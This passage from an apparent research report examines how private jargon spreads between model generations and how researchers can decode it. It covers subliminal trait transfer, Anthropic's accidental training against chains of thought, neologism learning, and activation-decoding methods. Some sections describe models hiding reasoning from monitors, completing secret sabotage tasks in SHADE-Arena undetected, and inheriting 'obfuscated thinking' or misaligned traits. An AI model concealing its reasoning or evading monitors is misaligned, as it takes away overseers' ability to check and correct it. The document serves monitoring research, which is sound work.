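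Distillation can also carry labels into models from other companies. Anyone can run DeepSeek's R1 and train another model on its complete chains of thought. Some companies hide their models' reasoning and show mainly final answers and summaries, so outsiders who train on those outputs would mostly pick up the vocabulary of the replies. In Meta's experiment with named "behaviours", student models learned labels from a teacher's reasoning, but the researchers had asked for the names, and the experiment covered only one step from teacher to student.

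Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training, such as practice problems with solutions. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training materials for Claude Opus 4.8, along with public web pages. Those pages now include a great deal of text by models. Most of it is finished answers, but researchers have also published some of o3's reasoning, and discussions of that reasoning repeat "disclaim" and "marinade" many times. A later model could learn from these pages that reasoning models write this way. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.6 on data from users who had opted in, which presumably included some of Claude's own replies.

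### How quickly a label could spread

A simple model shows what it would take for a rare term to become common. Let p be the share of a model's texts that contain the term. The developer selects some of those texts to train the next model, and is 1 + s times as likely to keep a text that has the term as one that doesn't. If the next model uses the term exactly as often as its training text does, the new share p′ satisfies

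p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p).

The term's odds therefore multiply by 1 + s in each generation. Suppose s is 1, so that texts with the term are twice as likely to survive selection, and the term starts in 0.1 percent of texts. After five generations it appears in about 3 percent. After ten, its odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and it appears in about half. After thirteen it appears in 89 percent. A reviewer who samples a few dozen transcripts could easily miss the term until it is about to become common.

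An s of 1 is a strong preference, though. In the earlier invoice example, attempts with "ghost cent" succeeded 72 percent of the time and attempts with "rounding error" 70 percent. If the developer keeps every correct solution and nothing else, s is only about 0.03, and a rare term takes about 25 generations to double. Over a few model releases, selection this weak would have little effect compared with the reinforcement learning each model goes through.

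Adding fresh text that doesn't contain the term slows its spread further. If fresh text makes up a share h of the training data, then

p′ = (1 − h)(1 + s)p/(1 + sp).

While p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the term spreads only if (1 − h)(1 + s) is greater than 1. With s = 1, the term dies out if at least half of the text is fresh. If only 20 percent is fresh, the term becomes about 1.6 times as common each generation while it is rare, then levels off at 60 percent of the model's texts. With s = 0.03, about 3 percent of fresh text is enough to stop it from spreading.

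These results hold only if the developer's selection favours the term equally in every generation, the term keeps its meaning, and reinforcement learning does not change how often the model uses it. Fresh text must also be free of the term, which becomes less likely once people have posted the model's writing online. The formula also leaves out chance. If a term appears in 0.1 percent of texts and the developer picks 1,000 of them at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the term, in which case the term may disappear.

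### What repeated copying does to a language

Linguists have studied a similar process called "iterated learning", in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people made-up words for moving coloured shapes, then used each person's test answers as the next person's lesson. Over ten generations the languages became easier to learn, partly because a single word came to cover many pictures. In a second version, the researchers removed duplicate words before passing each language on, and the languages developed reusable parts for colour, shape and movement.

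The rule for what to pass on changed the result, even though nobody in the chain was trying to design a language. A developer who filters transcripts between model generations has a similar influence. The first version also suggests that a label could become broader as it passes through a series of models. A model that learns "ghost cent" from examples has to guess what the term covers, as the agent did with its memory file, and may start to use it for any small discrepancy.

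Research on "model collapse" suggests that rare terms may instead be lost. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got worse when each generation trained on text from the previous one. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample often leaves it out. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data. Other researchers have found that adding model-written text to the original data, instead of replacing it, can prevent the collapse.

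A newly coined label is rare, so unless something selects for it, repeated copying should tend to remove it. Kirby and colleagues studied people naming pictures, and Shumailov and colleagues used Wikipedia text, so neither experiment used chains of thought.

### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case of a word habit spreading through several commercial models, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, as the company describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at first, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

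Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Its prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with either word higher. Developers had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

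OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. A reward for playful style happens to favour creature words, so the model uses them more often. Developers then put some of the model's outputs into fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the model overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

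OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool.

This is good evidence that a word can spread well beyond the setting where training rewarded it. Mythos 5's card-puzzle shorthand could conceivably spread to other tasks in the same way. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about inheritance between models, because OpenAI did not measure how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning data and how much from the model's own reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have separated these effects by training two copies of the model, one with the creature texts and one without.

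The case also concerns ChatGPT's replies, which millions of people read and complained about. Few people outside a company ever see its models' raw reasoning, so a similar habit there could last much longer before anyone noticed. "Goblin" also kept its ordinary meaning, unlike o3's "watchers", so OpenAI could track the habit by counting the word.

### Traits that pass without the word

Filtering out a word may not remove everything that comes with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved an animal, such as cats, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the outputs made up entirely of numbers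 and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. They then asked the student 50 questions about things like its favourite animal, 100 times each.

With a wolf-loving teacher, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. A student trained and tested with the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", followed by a sentence about being helpful, mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent. When the prompt named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead for both training and testing, the figure was 97.9 percent. But when the researchers tested the student from the 50.4 percent case with an empty system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of its answers. Much of the effect also disappeared when they switched off the student's training only at the word "Qwen".

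The method of fine-tuning mattered too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α controls its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore call it a fragile artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

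A second study explains how numbers can carry a preference at all. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal state. They calculated this vector as the average difference that the instruction makes,

v = E[h(instruction + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)],

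where h is the model's internal state and x is a request for numbers. The vector makes the model more likely to talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student that learns to imitate those numbers ends up with a similar vector, and with it the interest in cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

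The vector's effect on numbers is specific to each model, so there is no reason to expect a different model trained on the same numbers to acquire the vector. This is consistent with IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, in which Cloud says that transfer occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model, which limits the settings developers need to worry about.

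In one version of the 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on filtered chains of thought from a misaligned teacher, one that had learned harmful behaviour. According to IBM, the student gave misaligned responses to open-ended prompts, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

The experiments transferred broad traits, such as a favourite animal or a tendency to give harmful answers. They don't show that a private word can pass between models, and a private meaning for "harbour" is much more specific than those traits. A direct test would be to train a teacher to use "harbour" for the rounding step, train a student only on the teacher's solutions that don't contain the word, and check how the student interprets it. Because the effect is so fragile, a label seems more likely to spread by appearing in the training text than by hidden transfer.

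### How Anthropic exposed reasoning text to training

Fine-tuning on earlier reasoning can also pass on habits of leaving things out. This became a practical concern when Anthropic discovered that it had repeatedly exposed Claude's chains of thought (CoT) to its reward process. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the incidents.

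The earliest case concerned Claude Opus 4, and Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure. Later cases were technical errors. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the reward for Opus 4.6 had depended on the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

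Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error. In about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code calculating the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader of Redwood's post later added figures for two more models, which complete the table.

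| Model | Episodes in which the reward process could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Some; Redwood gives no share |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Affected by the larger error; Anthropic's update gives no share |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% from one error, plus an unstated share from the larger one |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 |

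Mythos 5 came later and, as its own system card acknowledges, technical errors exposed some of its reasoning too.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the exposure had any effect. One argued that the reasoning would have made no difference on office and computer tasks, because the reward there depends on whether the model finished the work. Another replied that a reward model might well give an attempt a lower score if the reasoning showed that the model intended to cheat. Anthropic's update gives the second reader some support, because it says that the reasoning in some cases went to preference models, which score the quality of a response. The reasoning could easily have affected those scores. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

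Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 suggests that the effect was modest. According to the reader who supplied the figures, the sharp drop in exposure did not significantly change how often the model completed a secret task undetected, or how much its reasoning revealed in OpenAI's monitoring tests. However, Opus 4.8 had less control over its reasoning than other recent Claude models, as one would expect if models learn control from exposure. But the two models also differed in other ways, and both may have inherited habits from earlier models.

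Redwood considers the process failure at least as serious as the effect on these particular models. It estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by checking exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8 percent of episodes were faulty, the chance that all 100 would be free of the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error would have been much harder to find this way, since 100 random episodes would include one of its cases less than 1 percent of the time. For that kind of error, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in sampled transcripts and checking whether the reward changes.

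### What a later model inherits

Redwood warns that if developers start new models off by training them on reasoning from the affected ones, the new models "could partially inherit obfuscated thinking". Anthropic describes such a chain for Mythos Preview. Early in the model's training, the company used supervised learning on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves been trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Some of the transcripts also passed through filters that had access to the reasoning, so the selection in the formula above depended partly on the reasoning text.

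In the SHADE-Arena sabotage test, Opus 4.5 mentioned its secret task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26 percent of the time. Anthropic suggests that training on earlier models' reasoning may help explain why its newer models do not reliably mention such tasks. Another possible factor is that the newer models sometimes write text resembling their reasoning in their replies, where ordinary training can shape it.

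Inheritance alone cannot easily explain the drop, though, because Opus 4.5 had also trained on earlier models' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely due to training pressure but not mainly to the accidents. He thinks a bigger factor is that Claude does not sharply distinguish its reasoning from its replies, so training the replies to look good also changes the reasoning.

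This pressure may even have reduced private vocabulary, since a preference model that reads the reasoning would probably favour clear sentences over "disclaim disclaim illusions". The risk, as with DeepSeek's language reward, is that a model can learn to write clearly while revealing less.

### The same loop can preserve plain language

If strange words can pass from one model to the next, ordinary ones can too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's reasoning was consistently understandable and used the same kind of language as its replies. One participant in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggested that Claude's reasoning is much easier to read than o3's because Anthropic once put some pressure on its models' reasoning, then trained newer models on the readable text that resulted. Claude's shorter chains of thought could also contribute to the difference.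 Other participants pointed out that users may be reading a second model's summaries of the reasoning, which would make the comparison unreliable.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6's plain-looking text contained hidden information. It fine-tuned one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with Opus 4.6's own reasoning, and a second copy on the same transcripts after Claude Sonnet 4 had paraphrased the reasoning. If the original wording had contained a private code, paraphrasing should have destroyed most of it, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies scored about the same on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. A similar test of Mythos Preview gave the same result.

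These tests also bear on transmission, because in each one a new model learned to reason from an older model's text. The new model did almost as well when that text was reworded, which is evidence against useful private meanings in mathematics. But a paraphraser that doesn't understand "ghost cent" may copy it unchanged. The models trained on the original and the reworded text would then both learn the label, and the comparison would show no difference.

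The formula for the spread of a term also describes its decline. If a developer keeps texts with an undefined label only half as often as texts without it, s is −0.5, and a label that appears in half of all texts falls to 0.1 percent in ten generations. DeepSeek did something similar in one step when it removed mixed-language solutions from R1's fine-tuning data. Such a filter only works on labels that somebody has recognised, and the next round of reinforcement learning can still produce new ones. Anthropic may have started Mythos 5 on readable transcripts, as it did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the model still drifted into skulls and "rotator-slot-SINGLE" on long card puzzles.

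No public study seems to have followed a coined term in reasoning text from one model generation to the next, so the strength of either effect in practice is unknown. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 kept part of o3's odd vocabulary, and "let's craft" has appeared in several later ones. They may have learned these words from o3's reasoning, or similar training may have produced them again. A developer could find out by counting such words in each model's fine-tuning data and in its reasoning at successive checkpoints. A cleaner experiment would replace "rounding error" with "ghost cent" in half of one model's transcripts, train one successor on the altered set and another on the original, and check which of them still used "ghost cent" after reinforcement learning.

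## Asking a model what a new word means: neologism learning

A developer who finds an undefined label like "ghost cent" in a model's reasoning could ask the model what it means. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested how well this works using words they had created themselves. They knew what each word was supposed to mean, so they could check the model's answer, which nobody can do for o3's "illusions".

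### The case for shared new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and people still haven't worked out the general idea behind it. But people can learn some machine concepts. Other researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

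A new word makes such a concept easy to mention and combine with others, as "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". It can also stop people from assuming too much about what the concept means. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a part of a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think a made-up name would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from theirs. By the same reasoning, "watchers" is a more misleading label than "ghost cent".

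Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already be able to describe any concept, if only at length, but argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to reuse. That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that models have concepts people could never put into English. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that having a name for something is different from understanding it.

### Training one word and nothing else

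A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Neologism learning adds one new token and adjusts only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To create a word for single-sentence answers, they took 700 varied questions and added "Give me a ~concept answer" to each, where "~concept" stands for the new word. They paired each question with a one-sentence response as the preferred answer and one of the model's usual long responses as the rejected answer. Three samples per question gave 2,100 training examples. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".

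For a prompt x and a response y, let

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x),

where p is the probability the model gives the response with the current embedding and p₀ is the probability before training. If y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]) − log σ(β r(y₊)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The first term favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The second makes the preferred response more probable in its own right, so the model can't do well merely by making the rejected one less likely. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is about 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training raises r(y₊) to 10 and lowers r(y₋) to −5, the loss falls to about 0.18.

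The researchers trained words for seven concepts and tested each on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

For the single-sentence concept, Gemma's usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. Across the seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the usual responses and the training examples. The researchers also trained words for five more specific concepts, such as references to islands. Four of these words worked about as well as describing the concept in the prompt, or better.

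### "Lack", "unrivaled" and a digital shrug

Gemma could often describe what the words meant, even though none of the training examples did. It wrote of the word for wrong answers, "They're like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question." Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization.

To test a description, they replaced the new word in the prompt with it and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. They tried single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and supplied the first few words of each reply, such as "Okay, ~concept responses are characterized by". A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed the replies into one instruction. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each version closed.

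| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

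In an early experiment with the single-sentence word, researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its answer included "lack", along with a made-up etymology that traced the word to Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65 percent of the gap. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

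Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms because they affect a model in the same way as the new word, though to people the two look unrelated. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "nonfunctional" one made it refuse more often.

Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the word each embedding started from. The word for using "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". A model asked about its own jargon might likewise give a word's old meaning even if its use of the word had changed during training.

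A high score in plug-in evaluation doesn't guarantee a good definition either. The long description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, but it included an instruction to reply often with a random word or a string of characters. That produces wrong answers, but not necessarily the kind the new word produced. The post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that the conditions under which self-verbalization works are unknown.

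### Using a word correctly and defining it wrongly

Later experiments produced worse definitions. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B a word for child-friendly answers, "~kidmode". The model gave sensible synonyms, including "childlike" and "simple", but when asked to describe such answers, it sometimes coined further words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce "~kidmode", which the model had hardly ever had to write during training.

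In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) report the clearest failures. They wanted to attach bad behaviour to a made-up token during training and then remove the token before release, so that users could not trigger the behaviour. They first trained a token to stand for reckless sports advice in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Training included questions about whether an answer contained the trait and which of two answers had more of it, and the models learned to answer both kinds with at least 93 percent accuracy.

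Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning of the token. Qwen's answers included "risky" and "careless", but its most common answer was "imbalance". Gemma most often answered "understand" or "lied". OLMo favoured "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word the token's embedding started from. All three models could recognise reckless advice by the token's name, but only Qwen's definitions gave much hint of what the token meant.

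The definitions also failed a version of the plug-in test. After the harmful training, none of these synonyms raised the models' danger score by more than 0.035 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test was harder than Hewitt's because the extra training had tied the bad behaviour closely to the token itself.

In a pilot study with smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes also trained new words using only requests like "Give me a ~concept answer". In 11 of 12 cases, the models then failed tests that asked them to recognise or compare examples of the concept. A model may therefore respond correctly to a word in one kind of sentence and poorly in another.

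### A procedure for decoding one term

Jargon that a model develops for itself is harder to decode than words taught through neologism learning. The meaning of "~concept" comes from one embedding, while the meaning of a term learned through reinforcement learning can depend on changes throughout the network. Hewitt's version of Gemma could also process the new words but not generate them, whereas a model generates its own jargon. Most importantly, nobody has a set of examples that defines the jargon in advance.

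The same basic test could still work. Suppose a model that checks invoices keeps writing "ghost cent" without defining it. Researchers could take these steps:

1. Collect several hundred passages that contain the term, along with the files the model was reading. Sort them by apparent meaning and set some aside for testing.
2. Ask for a definition many times. Stop the reasoning just after the term and let the model continue from "by which I mean". Separately, ask another model to infer a definition from the passages.
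3. In the passages set aside, replace "ghost cent" with the proposed definition. In other copies, use a vague phrase such as "a certain problem", or a plausible definition that is deliberately wrong.
4. Let the model continue each version 50 times and compare what it does next.
5. Give the model new invoices and check whether the definition predicts which ones it will call ghost cents.

The fourth step can use an adapted version of Hewitt's measure of the gap closed. Suppose the model fixes the rounding code in 80 percent of continuations with the original term and 20 percent when "a certain problem" replaces it. If the model does so in 74 percent with the proposed definition instead, the definition recovers (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 90 percent, of the term's effect. If a wrong definition recovers only 25 percent, the test can distinguish the two definitions. But if the vague phrase also leads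 to a fix in 80 percent of cases, the surrounding text already determines what the model does, and the comparison provides no information about the term.

The procedure could go wrong if the term has several senses. "Ghost cent" might mean a rounding error in orders and a currency difference in refunds. If 90 percent of the passages are about orders, a definition that covers only rounding would do well on average but fail on every passage about refunds. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each group of passages, although a word like o3's "vantage" may have almost as many groups as passages.

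The model may also deny knowing the term, as o3 tended to do in conversation. Asking for the definition in the middle of the reasoning avoids this, but the model may then invent one to complete the sentence. To test for this, researchers could insert a phrase the model has never used, such as "lantern cent", and ask for its meaning in the same way. If the model defines that phrase just as confidently and consistently, its definition of "ghost cent" is weak evidence of what the term means.

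The hardest case is a plausible but wrong definition. The model might say that a ghost cent is any order whose total is one cent too high. If rounding caused every such error in the collected passages, replacing the term with this definition would change nothing. The mistake would appear only with a new kind of invoice, such as one with a price mistyped by a cent.

"Lack" shows the opposite problem. A word can have the intended effect on the model and still mislead a person, so researchers should also give the definition to people and ask them to predict what the model will do.

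Even a correct glossary would not make the reasoning legible by every standard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a score from 0 to 4 for how well a person can follow the reasoning without outside help. Reasoning that a person can follow only with a glossary should score poorly on that scale.

### Translating from the model's internal state

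Researchers can also try to find a term's meaning in the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes each token. This approach doesn't require the model to explain the term.

The simplest method, the logit lens, takes a vector from partway through the network and converts it into likely words as if it were the final output. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) used it to decode the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13. This cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, so "cent" becomes "prag". In the later middle layers, the lens often recovered the English word the model was encoding. They removed repeated words and had a small model turn the rest into readable paragraphs. A larger model compared these paragraphs with the true reasoning and found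 a substantial match, especially when they kept only the lens's more confident readings.

The method did not need the key to the cipher, but a cipher is easier to interpret than jargon because every coded word has an exact English equivalent. The researchers had also trained the model on its own English reasoning converted to ROT-13, so its internal reasoning may have stayed close to English. Fang and Marks warn that encodings that arise in reinforcement learning may not correspond to English as closely. Africa and Holmes had less success with their made-up token. At the token's own position, the lens produced only fragments with no stable meaning.

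Activation oracles are more flexible. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, including about information the text never states. A researcher could give an oracle the activations at "ghost cent" and ask what kind of error the term refers to. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then be no better than a guess from context.

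*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't require asking the model a question. One model turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and a second model turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the explanation has to preserve information about h.

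This can reveal things that researchers would not have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They could also change what the model wrote by editing an explanation and adjusting the model's activation to match. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation of a half-finished rhyme, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

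The explanations usually get the general theme right but often get details wrong. For example, an explanation of "ghost cent" might correctly mention accounting errors but wrongly attribute them to a discount. Such an explanation could help a researcher think of possible definitions, but not determine which one is correct.

The explanations can also develop a private vocabulary. In some early runs, which did not start by training both models on readable summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score cannot rule out such a code. Suppose the first model always writes "currency" for "rounding" and "rounding" for "currency", and the second model swaps them back. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but a person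 reading the explanation will mistake one concept for the other.

Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of the two autoencoders tested, the one for Gemma. The explanations from both had a more basic weakness, which was that they gave a language model little help in picking out a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. On a scale where 0 percent is the model's score with mismatched explanations and 100 percent is a perfect score, it scored 12 percent with the explanations for Qwen and about 25 percent with those for Gemma. It scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. These conversations were in ordinary language, so the explanations might be more useful relative to the transcript when the transcript is full of jargon.

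Researchers are trying to make the explanations more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims through several changes, including the use of activations from more than one layer and position. It also found that longer training can make the explanations less useful for some audits. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made explanations more informative but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept most of the benefit while limiting the added errors.

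For a term like "ghost cent", researchers could explain the activation at every place it appears, look for recurring themes, and test the resulting definition by substitution. The most informative passages would be those that mention neither rounding nor prices near the term. If the explanations still repeatedly mentioned rounding there, they would be less likely to be guesses from context.

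## Useful shorthand, accident or unfamiliar style: the dispute over what causes the strange words

A developer with a correct definition of "ghost cent" would know what the term means, but not why the model started using it. The cause affects what the developer should do about the term. If it helps the model reason, banning it may lower accuracy or lengthen the reasoning. If it has no function, the developer can filter it out of the training text with little downside.

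Researchers have argued about causes mostly in blog posts and comment threads. They offer five main explanations:

- Efficient shorthand: the words help the model reason better or in fewer tokens, so training favours them.
- Drift: nothing in outcome-based training holds meanings still, so they wander, much as the language of an isolated island would.
- Leftovers: the words once appeared near reasoning that earned a reward, and now do nothing.
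- Borrowed human style: the model imitates people's hurried notes, which outsiders also struggle to read.
- Training choices: the words come from a particular company's starting data, penalties or safety training.

### Sorting the strange text

In 2025, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a typology that sorts strange reasoning by whether the text helps the model and whether it amounts to thought. Efficient shorthand is thought that helps the model, while leftovers are neither helpful nor thought. Text could also help without being thought, as in what 1a3orn calls a "context refresh". A model that keeps trying the same failed approach might write filler until that approach is hundreds of tokens back and has less influence on what comes next.

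The typology includes two further causes. Habits that a model learned separately might interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A model might also be hiding its thoughts on purpose, though 1a3orn finds this hard to believe unless developers train on the content of the reasoning. The cause of a word's use could also change over time, so that a word that starts as a leftover later becomes useful.

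One model can produce several kinds of strange text. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research thinks o3's long identical repetitions almost certainly serve no function, but is sure that some other uses of the same words do. Repetitions of a phrase like "they parted disclaim marinade" are therefore poor evidence about whether "watchers" serves a function in o3's reasoning.

Some strange text comes from badly configured servers rather than from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist describes the output of such R1 servers as "token soup", which can appear in the model's replies as well as its reasoning.

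### Shorthand that saves no tokens

1a3orn developed the borrowed-style explanation in a later essay about DeepSeek V3.2, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began in fairly complete sentences, but as it went on it dropped verbs such as "is", left out spaces after commas and occasionally used a Chinese phrase. DeepSeek had trained it with a penalty for length, so these changes could easily be read as the model inventing a compressed language.

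1a3orn counted the tokens and found that the abbreviations often saved none. "Dog" is one token, but the model's "Dg" is two. "Fish" is one and "Fs" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names. Dropping letters saves effort for someone writing by hand, but it saves a model work only if it reduces the number of tokens.

One model's chain of thought also contained a mistake that people make when typing Chinese. It included "也不知到", which makes no sense, in place of "也不知道", roughly "also don't know". The last characters are both pronounced "dào", so someone typing phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who did. After reading hundreds of chains of thought from open models, 1a3orn concluded that their shorthand came from human writing.

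This is good evidence of where the abbreviations came from, but weaker evidence of why they became common. Dropping verbs probably saves tokens, so a length penalty could favour a whole note-taking style, including a few abbreviations that use slightly more tokens than the full words. In that case, the borrowed-style and efficient-shorthand explanations would both be partly right. The token count also covers only one passage.

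Wording that comes from human writing can still be hard to read. Schoen points out that people's private notes drift too, and a model's notes could become just as hard for anyone else to use. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning on the card puzzle, with its skulls and hyphens, also resembles a frustrated person's notes.

1a3orn also doubts that a model would benefit from inventing an entire language. People who solve hard problems often add notation to an existing language, as the inventors of calculus did, and Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. Commenters replied that a model reasoning for itself, unlike people, doesn't have to keep its language understandable to others. They added that a model needn't invent a language deliberately, because training continually adjusts how it represents every token.

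### Whether training should remove useless words

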